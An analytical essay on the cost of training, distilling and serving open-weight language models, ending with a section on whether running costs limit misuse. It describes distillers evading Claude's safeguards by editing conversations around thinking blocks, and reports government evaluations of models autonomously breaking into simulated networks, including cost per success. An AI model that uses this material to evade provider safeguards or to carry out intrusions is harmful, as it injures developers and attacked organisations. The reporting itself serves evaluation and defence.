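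Training runs also go wrong, though this seems to matter less. The K2-Horizon team had to rewind its flagship model's pre-training 40 times to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one, but the longest rewind discarded less than 1% of the run.

Even if tripled, every figure in the table would still be well below the cost of the leading American training runs of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, cost around $500 million.

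### How much developers spend before the final run

Companies rarely disclose their R&D compute spending, but the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad) had to when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared the disclosed spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, allowing one quarter between spending and release. They added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

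| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs using essentially the formula above. They drew 50,000 random combinations of chip speed and rent from their assumed ranges. They also varied the amount of arithmetic for models whose developers had disclosed too little to calculate it.

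MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 affects the results more than any other model. It may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that is a lower bound because the company's R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

The other two totals are also uncertain. Z.ai's covers only computing that it bought from others, not its own hardware. OpenAI's depends on the assumed lifespan of its research computers. Epoch AI started from reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for a year's depreciation on those computers, then assumed that they wear out in two years, which gives $5 billion. By the same arithmetic, a four-year life would give $7 billion and lower the final runs' share to about 7%.

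The shares also measure spending, and experiments account for a smaller share of the operations because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. All three periods ended before the models in the 2026 table came out.

Even after any plausible correction, most spending on R&D compute still goes to work other than final training runs. If a developer released only the $12.5 million example model in a year, and the final run's share of its R&D compute fell between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, that compute would cost $55 million to $130 million in total. OpenAI's R&D compute was 23 to 35 times that of the two Chinese companies, which is a large gap but far smaller than the 900 times that comes from comparing it with DeepSeek's final run.

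### Why followers pay less

If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a developer that already knows can skip much of it. Denain and Wu therefore expect companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's does not. They conclude that three data points with wide error bars can't settle the question.

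Technical reports give more direct evidence. For A.X K2, SK Telecom adopted DeepSeek's method for processing long documents, used Moonshot's findings to choose part of the network's layout, and relied heavily on a web-text dataset that Nvidia had published. It also used stronger open models to generate new training data. The K2-Horizon team copied the basic dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3. For its flagship, the team started with DeepSeek-V3's batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its weights, then halved it after trials on small models suggested that would work better.

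The same team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate checkpoints and the code for every stage. A developer with those files could avoid many of the experiments but would still have to pay for its own final run.

Better methods also reduce the cost of the training run itself. Moonshot AI estimates that changes to K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. One of K3's main components is closely related to a technique that researchers introduced in late 2024. One K2-Horizon model nearly matches another that has seven times as many active parameters and was trained on the same data.

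Some savings are more mundane. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model that started training from its predecessor's weights instead of the random numbers most developers start with. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, fits more text into each token. The model was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and other tokenizers would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Training costs fall roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

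Newer chips make training cheaper if their rent rises more slowly than their speed. SK Telecom's plan implies about 5.2 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each B200, compared with about 3.3 × 10^14 from each of DeepSeek's H800s in 2024. On those figures, training on B200s is cheaper at any rent below about $3.20 an hour per chip. Chinese developers cannot legally buy the B200, so the saving goes mostly to followers in other countries.

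### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the most contested way of catching up, although developers routinely distill their own models. The Decoder notes that DeepSeek relied heavily on in-house distillation for V4, and that DeepSeek's own report doesn't confirm the suspicion that it also distilled GPT or Claude.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that a competitor can acquire powerful abilities this way for a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

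Nathan Lambert's reply in Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For the other two companies, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. This is far more than the 20 billion in the comparable dataset for Olmo 3, a model he worked on. He agreed that so much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, especially in a skill its developer had no other way to teach.

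But he did not think distillation was crucial to these companies' success. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and finding out which answers help is a research problem. Reinforcement learning further limits the benefit of distillation, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, which another company's model cannot generate. Generating them takes most of the computing at that stage.

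Distilled data isn't cheap at list prices either. Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder. At that price, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost about $4 million to $10 million if all were output, as much as many of the final runs in the table. So a follower probably saves less on the final run than on the experiments and data work it can skip. Lambert adds that Chinese developers are short of chips, and that paying for an API is one of their few other ways to get more computing power.

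His estimate also came before the largest known campaign. In September Anthropic named seven Chinese developers that it said had distilled Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one operation, by Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges. Under Lambert's assumptions about length, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, no longer a small supplement to a 30-trillion-token training set. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation the same week, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither disclosure measures how much the practice contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

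A large number of exchanges proves that a company wanted the data. Measuring how much the data helped would require training the same model with and without it, which only the developers can do. Lambert and others doubt that copying could explain most of K3's ability, which makes K3 the best evidence for his side, but Alibaba's campaign is the best evidence against him, because a company is unlikely to go to that much trouble for a trivial gain.

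### Whether developers can block it

In February, Lambert thought it was almost impossible to fully prevent distillation while companies sold API access to their best models. Eight months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's figure of a 10- to 100-fold reduction in reasoning tokens.

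Those tokens are valuable because they show how a model reaches an answer, which teaches a student model more than the answer alone. Claude can record its reasoning in what is called a thinking block. Anthropic says that distillers commonly edited the conversation around these blocks, for example by changing earlier messages or the instructions. New API accounts can no longer do this with several recent Claude models, and the restriction applies to every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Some legitimate developers also edit conversations and have had to adapt their software.

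Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, and its measures protect only Claude. Distillers can use another company's model, or buy transcripts of Claude's conversations from resellers, as ClawBeat reports some have done. They can also distill from open-weight models, as SK Telecom did, which API safeguards do not prevent. Distilling from open models will work better as K3 and its successors improve.

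Even so, a reduction of 90% or more is much better than Lambert's essay would lead readers to expect. It also supports his later argument that Anthropic should secure its own API before asking the government for help. If the reduction lasts and other American developers match it, followers will have to run more of their own experiments and pay for more of their own data, which would raise their costs even if the final training run stayed as cheap as it is now.

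### Who can afford a near-frontier release

Judging by who has already done it, a little over a dozen organisations can train a near-frontier model. In July, Lambert ranked the developers with the strongest models as Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Zhipu, Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. *K2-Horizon* compares its flagship with open models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Nvidia and the American start-up Thinking Machines, and reports that it comes first or second on most tests of coding and agent tasks but is weaker at expert-level science. Together with DeepSeek and the Abu Dhabi university behind *K2-Horizon*, these developers make 13 organisations in three countries. At least eight of them have published a strong recent model or promised to.

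Many more organisations could pay for a final run of $3 million to $30 million. Staying near the frontier also requires a research programme, and the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that computing would cost $100 million to $250 million a year, before salaries. Most large technology companies and dozens of governments could afford that, but the money would not guarantee success. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, an early 2026 conversation with the policy writer Dean Ball, Lambert said that Ai2, his employer at the time, could train decent models on a budget of around $100 million, but that he could already see them slipping behind.

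Training costs are rising. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about three times as much computation to train as V3, and K3 took about six times as much as K2 if K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would grow from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Lambert expected many open-model projects to end in some coming year because they were too expensive and too similar. He and Ball thought the gap between open models and the American frontier would widen, but K3 narrowed it within months, and the Abu Dhabi and South Korean models appeared between July and November. So far, cheaper methods seem to have offset much of the rise in costs for developers willing to stay slightly behind the frontier.

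They are less certain to keep giving the results away. The essay *Open Weight Durability* argues that open releases don't pay for themselves at any company now making them. It attributes these releases to a temporary mix of heavy investment, the prestige of open work, light regulation, and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic hold over other developers. A company that took the lead would probably stop releasing its models openly, and the author suspects this is as true of Chinese developers as of Meta. Nvidia has a more lasting motive, because free models give people a reason to buy its chips. Governments have one too, since a model that others control could be switched off. Lambert and Ball expect more state-backed models for this reason, and sovereign wealth funds could easily finance them.

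To suppress open weights, a government would need the number of willing publishers to fall almost to zero, and rising costs are nowhere near doing that. Chip controls, which Amodei favours, are more likely to slow the experiments behind the next model than to stop a developer from completing one final run. Gomes cites a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, that is 4,000 chips, more than the example run needs for its 90 days. A research programme needs far more computing, year after year. Moonshot's staff were shocked when Lambert joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand such chips to use.

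## When running a model costs more than training it

A developer pays for a model's final training run once, but running the model costs money every time somebody sends it a request. Whether running it costs more in total depends on how much people use it, and on whether the training cost includes only the final run or all the research behind the model.

In July, the analyst Ben Thompson described the difference in accounting terms in his newsletter, Stratechery. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* separates research and development (R&D), a fixed cost, from the cost of goods sold, which rises with sales. If a company spends $1 million on R&D, that cost is the same whether it then earns $100,000 or $100 million. But if it costs 50 cents to generate the tokens needed for each dollar of sales, the company spends $50,000 on inference in the first case and $50 million in the second. Most software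 companies have hardly had to think about the cost of goods sold.

Users of free weights avoid the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it. Anyone can download K3 without repaying Moonshot for its research, but they then have to find the chips to run it or pay a host that has them.

### Why R&D is hard to recover

Thompson expects AI to become a commodity for many tasks, so customers won't care which model they use. In a commodity market, the price settles near the production cost of the most expensive supplier that customers still need. Suppose three companies can each make ten units of the same product, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and customers want 25 units at $20. The first company earns $10 on each unit and the second earns $5. The third earns nothing to put towards research or debts, and it cannot raise its price to cover them.

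Open weights bring a developer closer to that situation, because several hosts can sell the same model. Moonshot can recover its research costs by serving K3 more cheaply than other hosts or by charging them for the right to sell it. That is presumably one reason its licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

The commodity argument doesn't fully apply yet, because demand for the best models exceeds the supply of chips. In a shortage, the real cost of serving a customer is the value of what else the chips could have been used for, as Thompson argued in April in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Microsoft, for example, missed investors' expectations for its cloud business because it kept chips for its own products. Someone who runs an open model avoids the developer's markup but still has to compete for chips.

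Thompson also doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to serve than American ones. OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for K3. But Thompson thinks the shortage lets OpenAI and Anthropic charge far more than they otherwise could, so these prices are weak evidence of how much the models cost to serve.

### The break-even point

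Of the roughly six operations that training takes per active parameter for each token, running a model needs only the two that go into its prediction. The arithmetic of inference matches that of the final training run when

2 × active parameters × tokens served = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

tokens served = 3 × training tokens

The number of active parameters cancels out, so the rule is the same for small and large models. The hypothetical model from the previous section trained on 30 trillion tokens, and serving 90 trillion would use as much compute as its training did. At one trillion tokens a day, it would reach that point in 90 days. SK Telecom's A.X K2 trained on 8.5 trillion tokens and would reach it after serving 25.5 trillion.

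The break-even point can come much sooner when measured in dollars. At $1 per million tokens, processing a trillion tokens a day costs $1 million a day, so spending on inference matches the cost of the example's $12.5 million training run after 12.5 days. If the developer's total R&D compute costs ten times as much as the final run, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, inference spending takes 125 days to match that total.

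The two answers for the final run differ because $1 per million tokens allows for much more than the computation itself. At the chip speed and rental price assumed for training, one chip would process a million tokens in 250 seconds, for about 14 cents. The rest of the dollar covers idle chips, less efficient use of busy ones, and the host's profit.

A dollar per million tokens is a realistic price, at least for agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens as typical of coding agents, and in one calculation assumes that 80% of the input comes from a cache. At Moonshot's prices for K3, that mix costs an average of $1.38 per million tokens. The host's own cost for the same tokens is much less certain.

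### What makes inference cheaper or dearer

A host's costs depend heavily on how many requests it can process together. The model reads all the input tokens at once, which keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step the chips fetch the weights from memory again. Epoch AI puts the weights of Kimi K2.6, K3's immediate predecessor, at 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips needs roughly a millisecond to fetch them, whether the model is writing for one user or hundreds.

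More users therefore share the same fetch, up to about 870 at once for requests with 8,000 input tokens. Beyond that limit, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and extra users only slow one another down. Relating each token to all the earlier ones, which the two-operations rule omits, takes more work as the text grows, so the limit drops to about 130 for requests with 25,000 input tokens.

Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit 111 real test runs and estimated that one such rack could generate 400,000 tokens a second while processing eight times as many input tokens. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that comes to about 2 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together. Requests with 128,000 input tokens would cost about three times as much.

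These figures are for a rack of recent chips that is always full. Epoch AI also guesses that Moonshot sells K2.6 at close to cost, for $4 per million output tokens. The full rack would cover its rent at 20 cents per million output tokens, even if customers paid nothing for input. Quiet hours, older chips and longer requests may explain some of that gap. Serving a large open model probably costs between a few cents and a dollar per million tokens, and that range is wide enough to change whether running the model costs more than training it.

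Caching matters almost as much. When an agent sends the same instructions and files again, the host can reuse the results it stored the first time, and Moonshot charges a tenth of the usual input price for those tokens. Without the cache, the average price of the K3 request above would be $3.46 per million tokens instead of $1.38. Token counts still include cached tokens, even though they need little new computation. With 80% of the input cached, only 6 of every 26 tokens need full processing, so the example model would have to serve 390 trillion counted tokens, rather than 90 trillion, before running it had taken as much computation as training it.

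Long reasoning raises the number of tokens in each answer. Thompson notes that K3 reportedly uses many more tokens than Sol, which he says cancels out its lower price. He is nearly right, since K3 was only 9% cheaper per task on the standard set of tests mentioned earlier, even though its output tokens cost half as much as Sol's. A model that reasons at length also answers fewer questions before the cost of running it matches the cost of training it.

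Training increasingly includes inference, because models generate a lot of text during reinforcement learning. Developers count that work as R&D, and it raises the cost of the final run, which delays the break-even point. If the example run cost three times as much, spending on inference at $1 per million tokens would exceed its cost after 37.5 days.

The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions for a model that serves one trillion tokens a day. The five-cent figure represents a well-run host with recent chips.

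| What inference has to match | Assumption | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of the final run | No caching | 90 |
| Arithmetic of the final run | 80% of input cached | 390 |
| Cost of the final run, $12.5 million | $1 per million tokens | 12.5 |
| Cost of the final run, $12.5 million | 5 cents per million tokens | 250 |
| Cost of all R&D compute, $125 million | $1 per million tokens | 125 |
| Cost of all R&D compute, $125 million | 5 cents per million tokens | 2,500 |

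### How many tokens models process

A trillion tokens a day is a lot for one model but a small part of the market. According to Epoch AI, Google recently said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, or about 104 trillion a day. The newsletter Exponential View put the worldwide total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or some 440 trillion a day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At that rate, they alone would have brought the example model to 90 trillion tokens in 45 days if they had used no other model.

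Google spreads its tokens over many models, most of them probably small, so company totals are a poor guide to how much any one model is used. The OpenRouter figures are more useful. The six Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens there in one November week, an average of 2.6 trillion a day each. At that rate, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would pass 90 trillion in 34 days. It would take nearly five months to pass 390 trillion, the figure that allows for caching.

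Five months is a long time for a leading model. K2.6 was still the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in late May, and Moonshot announced K3 less than eight weeks later. However, OpenRouter handles only part of these models' usage, so serving the most popular ones very likely takes more computation than their final training runs did.

Most published models are not popular. A model that serves ten billion tokens a day would take almost 25 years to reach 90 trillion, and training it will always have cost more than running it.

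### What the developers' accounts show

Few developers disclose what they spend on inference. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. For 2025, Anthropic reportedly had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that it spent $2.7 billion serving customers. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training. Epoch AI calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents.

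| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D compute per $1 of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.50 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $3.70 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $20 |

(Denain and Wu give almost the same figure for twelve months of MiniMax's R&D compute as this table gives for nine, so the two counts must differ in some way.)

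Sources disagree on how OpenAI divided its computing between R&D and inference in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from press reports that the split was roughly even. OpenAI's audited accounts, first published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, suggest that R&D still used more. *OpenAI, adding it up*, from the Substack newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, $10.59 billion recorded as R&D and $6.05 billion recorded as cost of revenue, a split of 64% to 36%. These payments total slightly more than the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, so they are a fair guide, though some of the money may have paid for other things.

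The best evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of the year, when its revenue was $16.286 billion. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that less than a third of the spending went on serving customers. That would put inference at under $3 billion for the six months, while R&D took more than half of the total, or at least $4.5 billion.

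Those figures also support Thompson's suspicion about prices. Anthropic earned more than $5 for every dollar it spent serving customers, up from about $1.70 in 2025. A company can charge that much only if customers have few alternatives or think they are worse.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to about $17 billion that quarter, but the company returned to an operating loss. It spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than in the whole first half of the year. Sacra says the company blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Sacra's figure covers more than the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show whether the balance between R&D and inference changed.

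Inference cost less than R&D compute in all of these accounts, though the two may have been equal at OpenAI in 2025. Except at Z.ai, inference cost more than final training runs alone. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, more than three times the roughly $500 million it spent on final runs. MiniMax spent slightly more on nine months of inference than on a year of final runs. Z.ai spent $9 million on six months of inference and about $27 million on a year of final runs.

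### Inference on other companies' servers

Z.ai's inference bill is so low partly because it publishes its models' weights, as MiniMax and Moonshot do, and other companies that run the models record the cost in their own accounts. A developer's inference spending can therefore greatly understate how much an open-weight model is used.

The same problem affects OpenAI's figures, because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and pays for that computing itself. The omission doesn't change the result for 2024. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's bill was significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's own $1.8 billion, and even a combined $3.6 billion would be well below $5 billion.

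The omission matters more for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Microsoft's computing for OpenAI models may have been as much as 25% of OpenAI's own capacity. If OpenAI split its own computing evenly between R&D and inference, including Microsoft's would raise inference to about 60% of the total. If OpenAI used 64% for R&D and 36% for inference, it would bring the two roughly level. Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from these services, so this use no longer shows up in OpenAI's income either.

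Anthropic's figures need no such correction because Anthropic pays for the computing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell Claude. Epoch AI estimates that this computing makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total.

Nobody has published a total for open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Hosts of open-weight models used some of the rest, but so did recommendation systems, image generators and smaller developers.

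OpenRouter usage gives a rough idea of the scale of deployment costs. A model that processes 2.6 trillion tokens a day processes about 960 trillion a year, which would cost $48 million at 5 cents per million tokens and $960 million at $1 per million. The earlier estimate of R&D compute spending for a developer near the frontier was $100 million to $250 million a year, but it uses figures from 2024 and 2025, and spending has probably risen since. Deploying one of the most popular open-weight models may therefore already cost more than all of its developer's R&D compute. At 5 cents per million tokens, deployment would cost less, unless use outside OpenRouter is several times larger than use on it.

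Thompson points out that whoever runs inference collects data on how people use the model, which helps in training the next one. When another company serves K3, Moonshot gives up some of that data but doesn't have to pay for the chips.

### Whether inference will keep growing faster

Thompson expects training costs to "skyrocket", but he predicts that the market for inference will grow much faster because agents can use a model continuously, without waiting for a person to type. He adds that he could not have been sure of this eight months earlier.

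According to Epoch AI, Google's token volume and Exponential View's estimate of worldwide token volume have both been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the largest language model training runs has grown more slowly, about fivefold a year since 2020.

Costs don't necessarily rise as fast as token use, because prices are falling. Epoch AI also finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If people had kept asking for the same quality of answer, ten times as many tokens might have cost no more than before. But they have mostly moved to better models and longer tasks. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use is growing faster than unit costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising.

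The company accounts are less clear, but they slightly support Thompson. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue, most of which is probably inference, grew by a factor of 2.8, from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. Its R&D spending, which includes salaries, grew by a factor of 2.5, from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, with inference taking about 40% of its computing budget in 2025 but less than a third in the first half of 2026. The two shares come from different methods and may not be strictly comparable, and Thompson was writing about the period after July. Even so, Anthropic was at the centre of the boom in agents, and its revenue in those six months was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. If rising demand automatically shifted spending towards inference, the shift should have appeared at Anthropic first.

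One reason it didn't is that a developer decides how to divide its chips. By May, Anthropic was short of computing and was lowering customers' quotas at peak hours, while most of its computing still went to R&D. Researchers have also become heavy users of agents, and this inference is counted as R&D. Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

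The supply of chips limits how fast inference can grow. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model like K2.6 was growing 3.4-fold a year, about a third as fast as demand. In November, it found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Hardware is therefore getting better at inference in particular, but capacity is still growing more slowly than token counts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

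Demand could also slow down. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to sudden success in "really just one use case", software development. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this use still has room to grow. Some Apple engineers may reportedly use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. If every software engineer who used AI daily in 2025 used as many tokens as Apple or Meta staff, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. With requests of 128,000 input tokens, the Nvidia racks that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 could have produced about 500 million a second. It is harder to predict whether other professions will follow.

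Thompson's forecast may come true for open-weight models sooner than for Anthropic. A host that serves K3 but develops no models of its own uses nearly all of its computing for inference. As customers move to such hosts, the world's spending shifts towards inference, even if every developer divides its own budget as before. The rapid growth of open-weight models on OpenRouter suggests that customers have begun to move.

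## Whether the cost of running a model limits its misuse

Serving a popular open-weight model to all its users may cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but someone who wants to misuse the model pays only for their own use. Nathan Lambert argues that even that is too expensive for most people, which means many more people could download a very large model than could use it. A government that agreed with him might leave published weights alone and instead control the chips and hosting companies that people need to run the models.

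In his April essay for Interconnects, Lambert wrote that spreading the abilities of a model like Claude Mythos would take the weights, the software that gives the model its tools, and the computing power to run it. He guessed that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing roughly $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. He concluded that a model like Mythos would help the best attackers but would not amount to "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

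### What one working copy costs

Lambert warned readers not to treat his numbers as ground truth, and they may be too high. A hundred H100s have 8 terabytes of memory, enough for 8 trillion parameters at eight bits each. Most of K3's weights are four bits each. At that size, 8 trillion parameters would take up about 4 terabytes, so 60 chips might be enough. His price also works out to about $4 per chip-hour, twice the rent assumed earlier for chips of that generation. Sixty chips at $2 an hour each would cost $2,900 a day, or about $1 million a year.

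Kimi K3 needs much less hardware. It fits on a server with eight B300s, which costs about $770 a day or $280,000 a year to rent at the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier for recent chips. Buying the chips at $40,000 each would cost $320,000. The older K2.6 fits on eight H100s, which cost $384 a day to rent at $2 per chip-hour. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters runs on a laptop for the price of the electricity, but it is far less capable.

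A year's rent also overstates the cost of most misuse, because cloud companies rent out chips by the hour. Someone who needed K3 for two days would pay about $1,500.

Most people don't need a server, because hosts sell access by the token. At K3's average price of $1.38 per million tokens, from the previous section, the $770 that a server rents for per day buys about 560 million tokens. Anyone who uses fewer than that in a day saves money by paying per token, and would rent a private server mainly for secrecy or to run an altered version. Lambert wrote, correctly, that people could not run a leading model on a laptop. He said the same of self-service cloud portals, but hosts were selling access to K3 on the day its weights came out.

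### Mass use and single attacks

An army or an industry needs to run many copies of a model at once. The 60 trillion tokens that Meta's 85,000 employees used in a month would cost $3 million at 5 cents per million tokens and $60 million at $1 per million. A government ministry of the same size could afford that, but it would also need the chips, which can be scarce no matter how much a buyer is willing to pay, as Moonshot found in July.

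A single attack takes much less computing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and its builders planted a route through it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

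In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed.

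The cheapest model didn't get as far as the others, but K3 later got further than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot charges less per token for K3 than Anthropic does for Opus 4.6, so a K3 run probably costs less than $85. At one success in ten, that is at most $850 per success, though ten attempts are too few to give a reliable rate.

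By December AISI had a much harder test, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted attack route, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's two Astra models broke into the network in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest run cost about $50.

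| Model | Weights | Test | Cost of one run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | The Last Ones | $1.19 | Got less far than GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | The Last Ones | $46 | Reached step 11 of 32 on average |
| Kimi K3 | Open | The Last Ones | Probably under $85 | Reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | $429 (median) | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
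| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | $168 (median) | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

The $168 figure is not a reliable estimate of the cost of breaking into a real company, given the test conditions described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had automated defences but no security staff watching it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks they are probably capable of more than the test showed.

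Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives some idea of how much the missing defenders matter. The older Astra model passed every network attack simulation but only 52% of the evasion tests, about the same as its predecessor. It also failed against fully hardened targets. An attack on a well-guarded company might therefore take many more attempts, with a risk of discovery each time.

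Running costs rise steeply as tasks get harder, but they begin to limit an attacker only when the task is almost beyond the model's ability. AISI has found that each doubling of the tokens a model may use raises its success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling added five percentage points, going from 40% to 60% would take four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. The average run in that study cost only about $10, so a run using 16 times as many tokens would cost about $160.

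GPT-6.2 Astra is also a closed model, so an attacker cannot download it and run it as AISI did. OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards and offers the more permissive version only to approved security users. The $168 is better evidence of what an attack might cost once an open-weight model is equally capable. That attack could well cost less. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost 40% as much as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 2% as much as Opus 4.5.

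These tests cover only hacking. Many of the same writers worry more about biological misuse, which running costs would hinder even less, because a person asking for expert advice uses far fewer tokens than an agent working alone for 15 hours. A million tokens from K3 cost at most $15. The price of the model won't stop an amateur, though a lack of laboratory skill or materials may.

### Attackers who already use open models

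*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published in November by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes real attacks using software in which an AI model works through the steps on its own. Security teams originally built such software to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen this rise since September and that organisations in several sectors were affected. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

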